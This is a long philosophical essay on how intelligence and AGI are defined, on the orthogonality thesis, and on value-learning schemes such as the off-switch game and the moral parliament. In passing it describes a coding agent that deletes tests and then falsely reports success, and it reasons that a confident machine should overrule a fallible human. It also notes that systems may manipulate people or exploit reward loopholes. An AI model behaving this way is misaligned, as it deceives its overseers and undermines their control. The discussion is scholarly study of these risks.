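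The formula also gives Block's machine a high score. Leike and Hutter show that a program can come close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in a table and then repeating a single action forever. This works because later rewards count for less in their version of the measure. If each reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, everything after step 50 makes up only about 0.5 per cent of the total, so a table of 50 steps is almost enough. Nobody knows how to fill in this table, because AIXI is not computable. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this kind of result, because they care whether a machine solves a huge range of problems, not whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table.

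### Learning quickly and making do

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks this misses what is interesting about intelligence. In 2019 he argued that skill alone is poor evidence of it, because developers can make a system skilled by building in knowledge or giving it huge amounts of practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it has had. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20 million, the first is more intelligent. Block's table is not intelligent by this definition, because it never learns anything.

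Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a series of tests made up of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. By April 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, the best individual models scored about 83 to 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and a system from Confluence Lab scored 97.9 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable because the competition limited entrants' computing power, but failure on such puzzles is no longer a reason to deny that machines are intelligent. High scores don't establish that a system is intelligent in Chollet's terms either, because developers may have trained it on thousands of similar puzzles or used a great deal of computing on each one, and both would lower its efficiency.

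Pei Wang, another AI researcher, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen reports a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers in which this was the most popular of nine definitions, with 56 per cent agreeing or strongly agreeing. Wang is more interested in how well a system uses what it has than in whether it succeeds. A doctor without a scanner may make the most reasonable diagnosis available and still be wrong, and on Wang's view the error need not count against her intelligence.

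Legg and Hutter make a similar point with a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. You get the note each time you say yes, so it is sensible to say yes again at the thirteenth. But you don't know that he will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive, but only by luck.

AIXI has the highest possible intelligence on Legg and Hutter's scale, but it isn't intelligent at all under Wang's definition. Wang requires an intelligent system to work with insufficient resources, and AIXI needs unlimited computation.

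### Six definitions by Carnap's criteria

Chen compared six definitions in January 2026, using Carnap's criteria for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. He wanted a definition that allows fair comparisons between humans and machines.

| Intelligence is … | In its favour | Chen's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | It is easy to test and has been useful in psychology | Developers can train a system for the test alone |
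| Solving complex problems | It is simple and close to how researchers evaluate AI | "Complex" is vague, and what is complex for a person may not be for a machine |
| Maximising reward | It is simple and has been useful in machine learning | A laundry robot could dirty clean clothes to earn more reward for washing them |
| Adapting to an environment | Experts come closest to agreeing on it | Bacteria and viruses adapt too |
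| Learning efficiently | It draws attention to how systems learn, and away from who has the most data | Children learn some things better than adults, but we don't think people become less intelligent as they grow up |
| Predicting accurately | It is easy to check, for people and machines alike | Weather-forecasting software would be intelligent |

Two of these objections are weaker than they seem. Chen takes the definition based on learning efficiency to assume unlimited data and computing power, which is almost the opposite of Chollet's view. Chollet takes experience into account because unlimited practice can make an unintelligent system look skilled. As for the objection about children, we do call them clever for picking things up quickly. Legg and Hutter suggest that people who disagree about whether a child is as intelligent as an adult are really disagreeing about how much time to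 allow for learning.

Chen proposes that intelligence combines the ability to make accurate predictions with the ability to benefit from them. He imagines two people who both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out at harvest time. Their predictions are equally good, but Chen considers the second person more intelligent. To compare people with laundry robots, he would put both in a simulated world, ask them when to hang the washing out and bring it in, and measure how wet the clothes were at the end.

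Chen concludes that today's AI agents are not truly intelligent, because they don't make predictions without prompting or don't act for their own benefit. The first reason already looks dated, since coding agents plan several steps ahead, run their code and revise the plan when a test fails. The second depends on what "benefit" means. If a machine must have well-being in order to benefit, the definition brings in disputes about what is good for someone, and whether a robot is intelligent could depend on whether it can feel anything. But Chen also says that people can act intelligently for the sake of their families or countries, so he seems to count whatever the agent values as a benefit. In that case, a robot that predicts rain and keeps the washing dry, as its designers intended, would seem to be intelligent.

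### Ten abilities and one score

Psychologists have their own definition of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as rotating shapes in their heads. The general factor, or *g*, is a statistical measure of what these results have in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to this work.

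*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines an AI system as having artificial general intelligence if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of those abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on many tests are related. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, adapts tests designed for people, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score, so an AI that matches the educated adult on everything gets 100 per cent.

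| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

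The website for the Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI* gives the same two totals. Companies have released stronger models since GPT-5, so 57 per cent is not an estimate for the best systems at the end of 2026.

This score measures something different from *g*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can learn a good deal about someone from a few tests. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, so its result on one test was a poor predictor of its result on another. The sum of the ten numbers measures how much of the list a system has covered, but it doesn't show that a general ability underlies the scores.

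A model can also get a high total score without the ability a user most needs. It could lose all ten points for memory and still score 90 per cent. One of the memory tests checks whether a system keeps applying a user's rules and corrections over time without being reminded. Alice's assistant needs this ability to act on a request she made months ago.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight, asking whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can really be generally intelligent. He adds that many current models compensate by handling very long texts at once or by looking things up in an external store. That workaround may not be such a failing, because people use diaries too. Most of us would also call someone with severe amnesia intelligent if they could still reason well, even if they couldn't form new long-term memories.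 Reynolds's objection seems stronger if "general intelligence" means the ability to do a job over many months than if it means the ability to think about many subjects.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average because strengths in some areas can make up for severe weaknesses in others. One alternative is the geometric mean, for which we multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because it scores 0 for storing memories. If that score rose to 1 out of 10, the geometric mean would jump to about 49 per cent, while the ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 58 per cent. The geometric mean penalises gaps, but here it makes one small improvement look like half the progress needed for general intelligence. Which average is better depends on how far the abilities can substitute for each other in the work we have in mind.

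### Has artificial general intelligence arrived?

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen argued with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks that AI already has general intelligence. They think a generally intelligent system needs enough breadth and depth of ability, and that critics ask for more than this when they demand perfection or a humanlike mind. No person excels at everything. Part of their evidence is that judges in Turing's imitation game took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.

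The philosopher Edward Feser rejects this argument. He thinks that intelligence involves grasping concepts, and that a computer only manipulates symbols that mean something to the people who use it. On this view, more humanlike answers show only that engineers have built a better simulation. Feser's objection goes further than Block's because it applies to any program, so no test result could answer it. Block's machine is suspicious because of the particular way it works, and we can check whether a real system works like that. Legg and Hutter respond to a similar argument, John Searle's "Chinese room", by saying that understanding matters to them only if it affects what a system can do. That is reasonable for someone who wants to build useful machines, but it doesn't show that Feser is wrong about what understanding is.

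Aguilera Briones tested a claim much like the one in *Nature*, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked it against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only when AGI was defined as good performance on tasks. It failed by Chollet's standard of learning efficiency, by the ten-ability score, and by a Google DeepMind scheme that ranks systems on both depth and breadth. That scheme had placed leading language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI". A definition based on replacing human workers could not be used to judge the claim without data on how much work the systems had taken over. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, and newer systems might do better on some of them. But his results show how people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about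 whether it is AGI.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that we can't define intelligence without specifying the tasks, how often each comes up, and what resources the system may use. "Human-level" does not specify these things, because people differ enormously and each is good mainly at what their surroundings have taught them. "Able to solve any problem" is an impossible standard, since mathematicians have proved that no program can solve certain problems.

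Suppose an assistant succeeds at every task except those that require it to remember something for weeks. It succeeds 98 per cent of the time if these make up 2 per cent of its tasks, but only 70 per cent of the time if they make up 30 per cent. Majumdar proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can be enough to make a system stop counting as AGI. If the pass mark is 98 per cent and memory tasks rise from 2 to 2.1 per cent, the assistant fails, but it is almost exactly as useful as before. The label can change suddenly when usefulness barely changes, which is a reason to report what a system can do along with any verdict on whether it is AGI.

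### Is the dispute about facts, words or purposes?

One way to tell whether a dispute about intelligence is only about the word is to stop using the word and see what people still disagree about. If Hendrycks and the four writers in *Nature* agreed on every factual question about what a model can do, such as whether it can learn a new game in 20 rounds, and differed only over whether AGI requires long-term memory, their remaining dispute would be about a word. Feser would still disagree with the four, because he denies that the machine grasps any concept. That is a substantive claim about minds, although testing the machine's abilities cannot settle it.

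People usually lose interest in an argument once they recognise that it is about a word, but this hasn't happened with "intelligence". Aguilera Briones suggests an explanation from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who in 1956 described essentially contested concepts, whose proper use people go on disputing without being confused. "Democracy" is an example. To call a country democratic is usually to praise it as well as describe it. Democracy also has several parts, such as free elections and equal influence, and people who weight them differently will classify the same country differently. More information about the country may not settle their disagreement. Each side also knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs.

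"Intelligence" fits much of this description. It is a word of praise, it covers several abilities, and people revise how they use it as new cases arise. Gallie also required the rivals to share an exemplar, a case from which they all draw the concept. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether "intelligence" meets this condition. Human beings seem the obvious candidate, and Hendrycks and colleagues call them the only existing example of general intelligence. But people can agree on that example and still disagree about which human abilities make it one. They would test for intelligence differently depending on whether they had in mind a chess player's skill, a child's quickness or a nurse's judgement.

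Some definitions of intelligence are still better than others. Measuring intelligence by running speed would be a mistake, and a definition can fail to do what its supporters want it to do. But Gallie's idea should make us doubt that further progress in AI will lead everyone to the same definition.

People also have practical reasons to keep disputing the definition. Whoever sets it helps decide when a company can announce that it has built AGI, which Aguilera Briones notes can affect the company's value, contractual rights and the timing of regulation. A company's definition isn't wrong just because the company profits from it, but it seems sensible to be as wary of that definition as we would be of a safety standard written by the firm being regulated.

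Small differences in wording can also matter a great deal. Expert surveys cited by Aguilera Briones give 2047 as the median date by which unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but they don't give the full automation of labour an even chance until 2116. The descriptions sound almost equivalent, yet the dates are 69 years apart, so we learn little from a forecast of when AGI will arrive unless we know exactly what the experts were asked to predict.

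Some purposes do require a single definition. If a contract gives one company new rights when another builds AGI, both have to know in advance what would count as AGI and who will decide. A law that imposes duties on the makers of AGI has to settle the same questions. These definitions don't have to capture what intelligence really is or agree with each other, just as a tax law and a parking rule can define "vehicle" differently. Researchers who track progress need to keep one measure fixed long enough to compare systems, but another group can use a different one. If lawmakers are worried about a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, they would do better to name it than to regulate "AGI" under a definition that may not cover it.

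Alice's programmer may not need the word "intelligence". The programmer can test separately for each ability the assistant needs, whereas a general intelligence score would not show which ability was missing.

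## Does intelligence include choosing good goals?

Most definitions of intelligence measure how well a system pursues a goal, not whether the goal is worth pursuing. John Rawls imagined a gifted man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Some people think a really intelligent person would choose a better goal. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent machine may also have good values. Otherwise, its designer has to supply them separately.

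### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and values are separate. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from the perpendicular axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, an agent could exist at nearly every point. A superintelligent machine, one far better than people at almost everything, might therefore have making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal.

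Bostrom's "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks he is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at arranging his life so that all his pain falls on Tuesdays.

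The thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. It would still be true if 999 out of every 1,000 superintelligent machines were kind, as long as machines with nearly any other goal could exist. *The Superintelligent Will* adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a machine any particular goal. Bostrom also thinks that a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humanlike values, but this is a separate claim about engineering. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise takes the thesis to mean only that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it has any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

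Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis by arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. One of its examples is AIXI, which maximises whatever reward its designers define.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Many people who worry about AI rely on the thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct their argument like this:

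1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning a risk of extinction.

Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true on its most natural reading, but that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the first, it means general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow. They try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout.

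Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. A machine that surpassed us in virtually every domain should be able to question its goals too, so the second premise now looks doubtful. AIXI doesn't support that premise here, because nothing in its design allows it to revise its reward.

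Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they don't threaten us, because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to think beyond the board in this way should also be able to reflect on its goal, and realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to allow the machine the first kind of thought but not the second.

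They don't conclude that AI is safe, because a machine with only instrumental intelligence could still do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### A machine that has no reason to change

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal. But it needs a standard to decide whether another goal would be better, and until it changes its goal, its only standard is its current goal. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It predicts a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches, so it keeps its goal. Parfit's young Russian reasoned in much the same way when he judged his later self by his present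 ideals and tried to bind that later self to them.

This reasoning can occasionally favour changing the goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The first machine would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

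People seem to change their goals much more readily than this. Häggström suggests that we do so partly because we don't know clearly what our final goals are. If a machine stopped making paperclips because it found something worthier to do, he would say that its final goal had always been something like "make paperclips until you find something better". This reply makes it true by definition that no machine rejects its final goal on finding a worthier one. Häggström admits that the reply is a little circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what his opponents doubt.

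He also denies that he draws an arbitrary line between thoughts. A superintelligent Go player could consider any moral claim that we can. It might even agree that killing everyone would reduce pleasure in the world, and reply that it cares only about Go. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues more generally that moral understanding does not entail moral motivation, so a machine could write excellent papers on ethics without wanting to act on them.

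Readers raised this objection when the two philosophers discussed their paper online. The philosophers answered that, on their interpretation, the thesis implies that a machine can't even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. Bostrom's wording doesn't support this, because he writes about which goals an agent can have, not which thoughts. But the philosophers also restated their argument to avoid the ambiguity. In this version, there is an existential risk if a single system could both escape human control and have any goal at all. They doubted that one system could do both, because the broad understanding it would need to escape our control would also lead it to question its goal.

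The dispute is therefore only partly about what "intelligence" means. Both sides accept that a very capable machine could reflect on its goals, but they disagree about whether reflection could give it a reason to change them and whether it would act on that reason.

### Hume, Kant and the unmoved professor

In the eighteenth century, David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act without some desire. In his view, we can use reason to learn what the world is like and how to get what we want, but not to settle what to want for its own sake. If he was right, a more capable reasoner will be better at achieving its goals and will drop plans that don't work, but reasoning alone won't give it new final goals. Two such reasoners could agree about every fact and still disagree about what to do.

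Immanuel Kant thought that reason can also criticise our goals. On his view, a rational agent can recognise that it must act only on rules that everyone could follow, and this recognition can motivate it to act. If more capable machines are also more rational in this sense, we should expect them to behave better.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) infers that if realism is correct, an AI system that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the true values whether or not its designers want it to. But realism alone doesn't imply this. A realist can agree with Hume about motivation, and accept that a machine might know that killing is wrong and not care. Häggström points out that the optimistic prediction needs three claims, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order:

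1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

The third is a strong form of internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. The true share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. PhilPeople's *Moral motivation* shows 41 per cent in favour of internalism and 39 per cent against among all 1,429 philosophers who answered the question.

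Most internalists also claim less than the Tall Order requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, moral judgements typically motivate us "at least to some degree", though we don't always do what we think we ought to. A machine might likewise have a slight motive to spare us and a much stronger one to make paperclips. For this reason, Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and beliefs can motivate by themselves.

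Even the strongest internalism may not rule out an intelligent machine with bad goals. Dung considers a professor of moral philosophy who gives other people excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. A strict internalist will say that when this professor says "I ought to help", he isn't sincerely making a moral judgement. Perhaps he only means that helping is what other people call right. The internalist can say the same about a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but such a machine would still be possible, however we describe what it says. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) distinguishes the abilities to work out what is right, to intend to do it, and to revise one's own principles. A test of moral reasoning may measure only the first.

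A Kantian can reply that a machine that ignores moral reasons isn't fully rational. Bostrom can accept that, because such a machine might still plan far better than we do. An essay published by Oxford University Press (2015) adds that if Kant's view leads reasoners to agree, it does so only for rational agents with conscious goals and plans. A machine could be extremely good at manipulating the world without being such an agent, so Kant's view of reason and Bostrom's view of intelligence could both be right.

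### Does intelligence need values in order to work?

Another objection comes from biology. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". An animal's values direct it to what is relevant. An animal that spits out bitter berries avoids many poisons without having to study them, and its eyes pick out food and danger instead of recording everything equally.

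Heylighen thinks that without such a filter, any intelligent agent would have far too much to consider. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go 30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, and the real world has many more possibilities. A machine that judged everything by its contribution to paperclips could never finish listing the obstacles, from termites to sunspots. Language models avoid this problem because they learn which continuations are plausible from human writing, and they absorb human values in the process. Heylighen expects that a language model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these systems.

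His argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some values to direct its attention, but they don't have to be good ones. A swindler, for example, has to be very sensitive to what his victims hope for and fear. Chess programs don't have to examine 10⁸⁸ games because they can judge which positions are promising, and these judgements serve only the goal of winning. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts don't transfer easily to other problems. That may make a single-minded machine harder to build, but such a machine could still learn many subsidiary values, such as keeping its power supply safe. To be dangerous, it would only have to deal with the important obstacles well enough that we couldn't stop it.

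The point about language models is stronger as a claim about what is likely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also notes their high degree of moral understanding, and argues that we can't simply assume a superintelligent system would be too crude to grasp what people mean. But the paper accepts that a system's goals may generalise badly in new situations. Developers also adjust language models by reinforcement learning after training them on human writing, and Heylighen himself warns that forcing a model to maximise one score would encourage it to exploit loopholes.

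The philosopher Peter Railton suggests a closer connection between intelligence and morality. Learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on the same development as learning to respond to other features, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If so, most systems that become highly intelligent may acquire moral abilities in the process. Dung answers that having moral abilities is different from having moral goals, so to undermine the thesis, someone would have to show that a system can't learn certain abilities unless it has certain goals.

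Dung thinks present methods give some evidence against the idea that high capability restricts a system's goals. Developers can train a system to be excellent at maximising almost any reward function, and some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. But he leaves open whether a system could learn to solve the whole range of complex real-world problems whichever reward it was trained on. If only some rewards would work, high capability would restrict a system's goals.

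### Wisdom as a separate ability

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, accepts that intelligence doesn't include choosing good goals, and calls what is missing "wisdom". Intelligence pursues an objective, and wisdom governs whether to pursue it and within what limits. In one of his examples, a user tells a coding agent to clean up a project's files. The agent deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code, then reports success. Chang proposes a separate layer that determines, before the system acts, how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses nobody could undo.

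A critic might say that wisdom is just more intelligence, since a more intelligent agent would have looked further ahead. Chang replies that the orthogonality thesis is true, and that it would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. This reply can't persuade anyone who doubts the thesis. He also observes that language models have become much more capable while faults such as flattering users have persisted. This is better evidence, but the critic can still say that the models aren't yet capable enough to be wise.

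The coding agent could support either side, because a more intelligent agent would have done better if the problem was that it didn't realise the user wanted to keep the tests. If it knew and deleted them anyway, because its objective counted only tidiness, the fault lay in its goal. Chang's distinction usefully divides up the work of design, but it relies on the orthogonality thesis and so can't be evidence for or against that thesis. His extra layer also doesn't choose its own values. Somebody has to decide whether Alice's assistant should look ahead a week or twenty years, and Chang wants the system to refer hard cases to legitimate human authorities.

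### What designers can expect from intelligence

If the thesis is true, designers can't learn which values to build in even from a perfect definition of intelligence. A more intelligent assistant might understand better than Alice does why she made each request. But it would use that understanding to help her only if its objective included helping her. An assistant built to sell burgers could use it to sell her more burgers.

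If the Tall Order holds instead, designers might leave some moral questions, such as how much weight to give future people, to sufficiently capable systems. They would need to know how capable a system must be, because it could do a great deal of harm before it reached that level. They might also dislike the system's answers. Häggström notes that if the true morality is to maximise pleasure, a machine that followed it might replace us with something that feels more pleasure than we do. The assistant would still have to learn Alice's preferences, since no moral truth determines whether she likes lentils.

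Häggström credits Armstrong with a possibility between these two. Suppose a machine's goal changes as the machine reflects, until it reaches one that further reflection doesn't change. The machine could stop at almost any goal under the orthogonality thesis, but at only one under the Tall Order. There might instead be a limited number of stopping points, some good for us and some terrible, with the starting goal determining which one the machine reaches. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, but they would still have to choose the right starting goal.

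Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks we should give it some probability. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. A 20 per cent chance that it is true would then lower the overall risk only to 0.8 × 10 = 8 per cent, so designers would still have nearly as much reason to specify a machine's values with care.

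## Which of these questions must be answered before AI systems act on the answers?

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what is good for people, and companies already sell assistants that act on people's behalf. Designers who can't wait for agreement can try to build systems that don't depend on it. They might have a system learn what people want, divide influence over its decisions among rival moral theories, predict what people would want on reflection, follow principles written in ordinary language, or work out the philosophical answers for itself. Each approach postpones some questions, but the system still has to act on answers to others.

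### Learning what people want

Russell and his colleagues turned his idea of a machine that learns people's preferences into a mathematical model called an assistance game. In this game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the machine can get more reward by finding out.

In one of Russell's examples, Harriet has a reason to teach her robot what she values, because the two share a reward. She can use both paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, but the robot doesn't know θ. Harriet first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, Harriet would make two paperclips (worth 1.04) rather than one of each (worth 1). But if two paperclips lead the robot to make 90 more, the total is worth only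 92 × 0.52 ≈ 47.8. If one of each leads it to make 50 of each, the total is 51 of each, worth 51. So she makes one of each, and the robot can infer that she values them about equally.

The off-switch game, which Russell and three colleagues published in 2017, applies the same idea to control. Suppose a machine is considering an act that is worth +50 to someone with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the person decide. Someone who knows what the act is worth will allow it if it is good and switch the machine off if it is bad. The expected values are

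acting at once: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−50) = 10
switching itself off: 0
deferring to the person: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30

The machine therefore does best by leaving the person in control. Its uncertainty gives it a reason not to disable its off switch, so it needs no separate rule.

This reason weakens if the person makes mistakes. If the person decides correctly with probability q, deferring is worth 50 × (0.6 + q − 1), which falls to 10 when q is 0.6. When the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring is better than acting only if the person is more likely to be right than the act is to be good. So a machine that is 95 per cent sure its plan is good should overrule someone who judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. That may be sensible if the machine's confidence is justified, but it gives people little protection from a machine that is confidently wrong.

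An assistance game postpones the question of what people want, but assumes that whoever holds the switch is the right judge. Alice's first request was that her assistant not defer to her later self, and the off-switch game doesn't specify which self should decide. The game also treats the value of the act as fixed. If the reward instead depends on what the person wants at the time, a machine that can talk people into liking its proposals may get more reward by persuading them than by asking.

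### When the right hypothesis is missing

A machine can learn only which of the possibilities its designers included is most likely. Suppose Alice's assistant assumes that she has one permanent favourite food and orders it 80 per cent of the time, choosing the other by mistake on the remaining days. It starts out thinking salad and burgers equally likely to be the favourite. She orders salad for ten days and then, having changed her mind, burgers for four. The odds in favour of salad are

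(0.8 ÷ 0.2)¹⁰ × (0.2 ÷ 0.8)⁴ = 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1.

The assistant is now 99.98 per cent sure that she prefers salad and counts all four burgers as mistakes. By the rule from the off-switch game, it should also overrule her if she objects, because it believes she is right only 80 per cent of the time.

If the designers had included the possibility that Alice's favourite changed after day ten, the same orders would have been 4⁴ = 256 times as probable under that hypothesis as under a permanent preference for salad. Even if the assistant had initially rated such a change a hundred times less likely than a permanent preference, it would now rate the change more likely. But because the assistant can't represent that hypothesis, no amount of data will lead it there. If Alice keeps ordering burgers, it will eventually conclude that burgers were her favourite all along.

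The designers can add changing preferences to the list of hypotheses. But for uncertainty about Alice to be useful, they must first decide what distinguishes a change in her preferences from a run of cravings, and which preference the assistant should serve after a change.

### Giving each moral theory some votes

Designers who don't know which moral theory is right can give each one some weight. One way is to multiply the value each theory assigns to an act by the probability that the theory is true, then add up the results, as decision theorists do with outcomes. But theories don't share a unit of value, and one that assigns very large values can dominate the total. If a theory with a probability of 1 per cent assigns an act a value of 10,000, it contributes 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 in favour of the act. A theory with a probability of 99 per cent that assigns a value of 10 to avoiding the act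 contributes only 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 against it.

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested imagining a moral parliament instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before they vote. To stop the largest party from winning everything, Bostrom proposed that the delegates bargain as if a vote of 60 to 40 gave the majority only a 60 per cent chance of winning.

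Suppose the parliament is designing Alice's assistant and has to decide two things: whether the assistant may refuse requests for a user's own good, and how much the suffering of farm animals should count when it suggests recipes. A theory based on autonomy has 60 per cent of the delegates, and hedonistic utilitarianism has 40. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Value of winning on refusals | Value of winning on animals |
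|---|---|---|
| Autonomy theory | 10 | 1 |
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | 1 | 10 |

If they vote on each issue separately, the expected value is 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 for the autonomy theory and 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 for the utilitarians. If they agree that each side will decide the issue it cares about more, both get 10. This doesn't require comparing one theory's units with the other's, because each side only compares the deal with its own expected result from voting separately.

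The parliament postpones the choice of a moral theory, but somebody still has to decide which theories get seats and how many. The designers also need rules for bargaining and for what happens if talks fail, and people who disagree about ethics may disagree about those rules too. Each theory must also be detailed enough to determine how its delegates vote. The delegates for a desire theory, for example, can't vote on Alice's burger until someone has worked out whether her first request still counts. The parliament helps most when it is clear what each theory recommends and we are unsure which to believe. It helps less with many of the difficulties with changing preferences, because they arise within a single theory.

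### What people would want on reflection

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up closer together. The AI would act where people's idealised wishes agreed, and he wanted it to be easier for disagreement to prevent an action than for agreement to permit one.

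This is an ambitious way to postpone the questions. The designers wouldn't have to know whether fish count morally or what makes a life go well, as long as the machine could work out what people would eventually conclude. But they would have to decide which people it should start from, how it should idealise them and how much agreement is enough.

The order of the improvements could matter as well. Suppose Alice wishes she were more disciplined, and doesn't know that her illness is milder than her doctor thought. If the machine imagines her becoming disciplined and then learning about her illness, she may enjoy her strict diet by then and want to keep it. If it imagines her learning about her illness first, she may stop wishing for discipline and go on eating burgers. Both versions of Alice know the same facts, so telling the machine to follow the informed Alice doesn't specify which one.

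The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself on this subject, describes a similar problem with whole moral outlooks. Suppose people are deciding whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. They have to extend moral practices learned from more familiar cases, and there may be no objectively correct way to do so. They may still care about doing it in their own way, even though they can't fully describe that way. Carlsmith adds that different people might extend the same values differently, however long they reflected. If so, humanity may have no single volition to extrapolate, and a machine that acted only where everyone's idealised wishes coincided might do very little.

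It would also be hard to check the machine's work. If it predicted that we would all give up meat after a thousand years of reflection, we could examine its reasons, but we couldn't compare the prediction with the result. Yudkowsky later advised against giving this goal to the first very powerful AI because it would be so hard to get right. That seems wise, but the first such system would then need some other goal.

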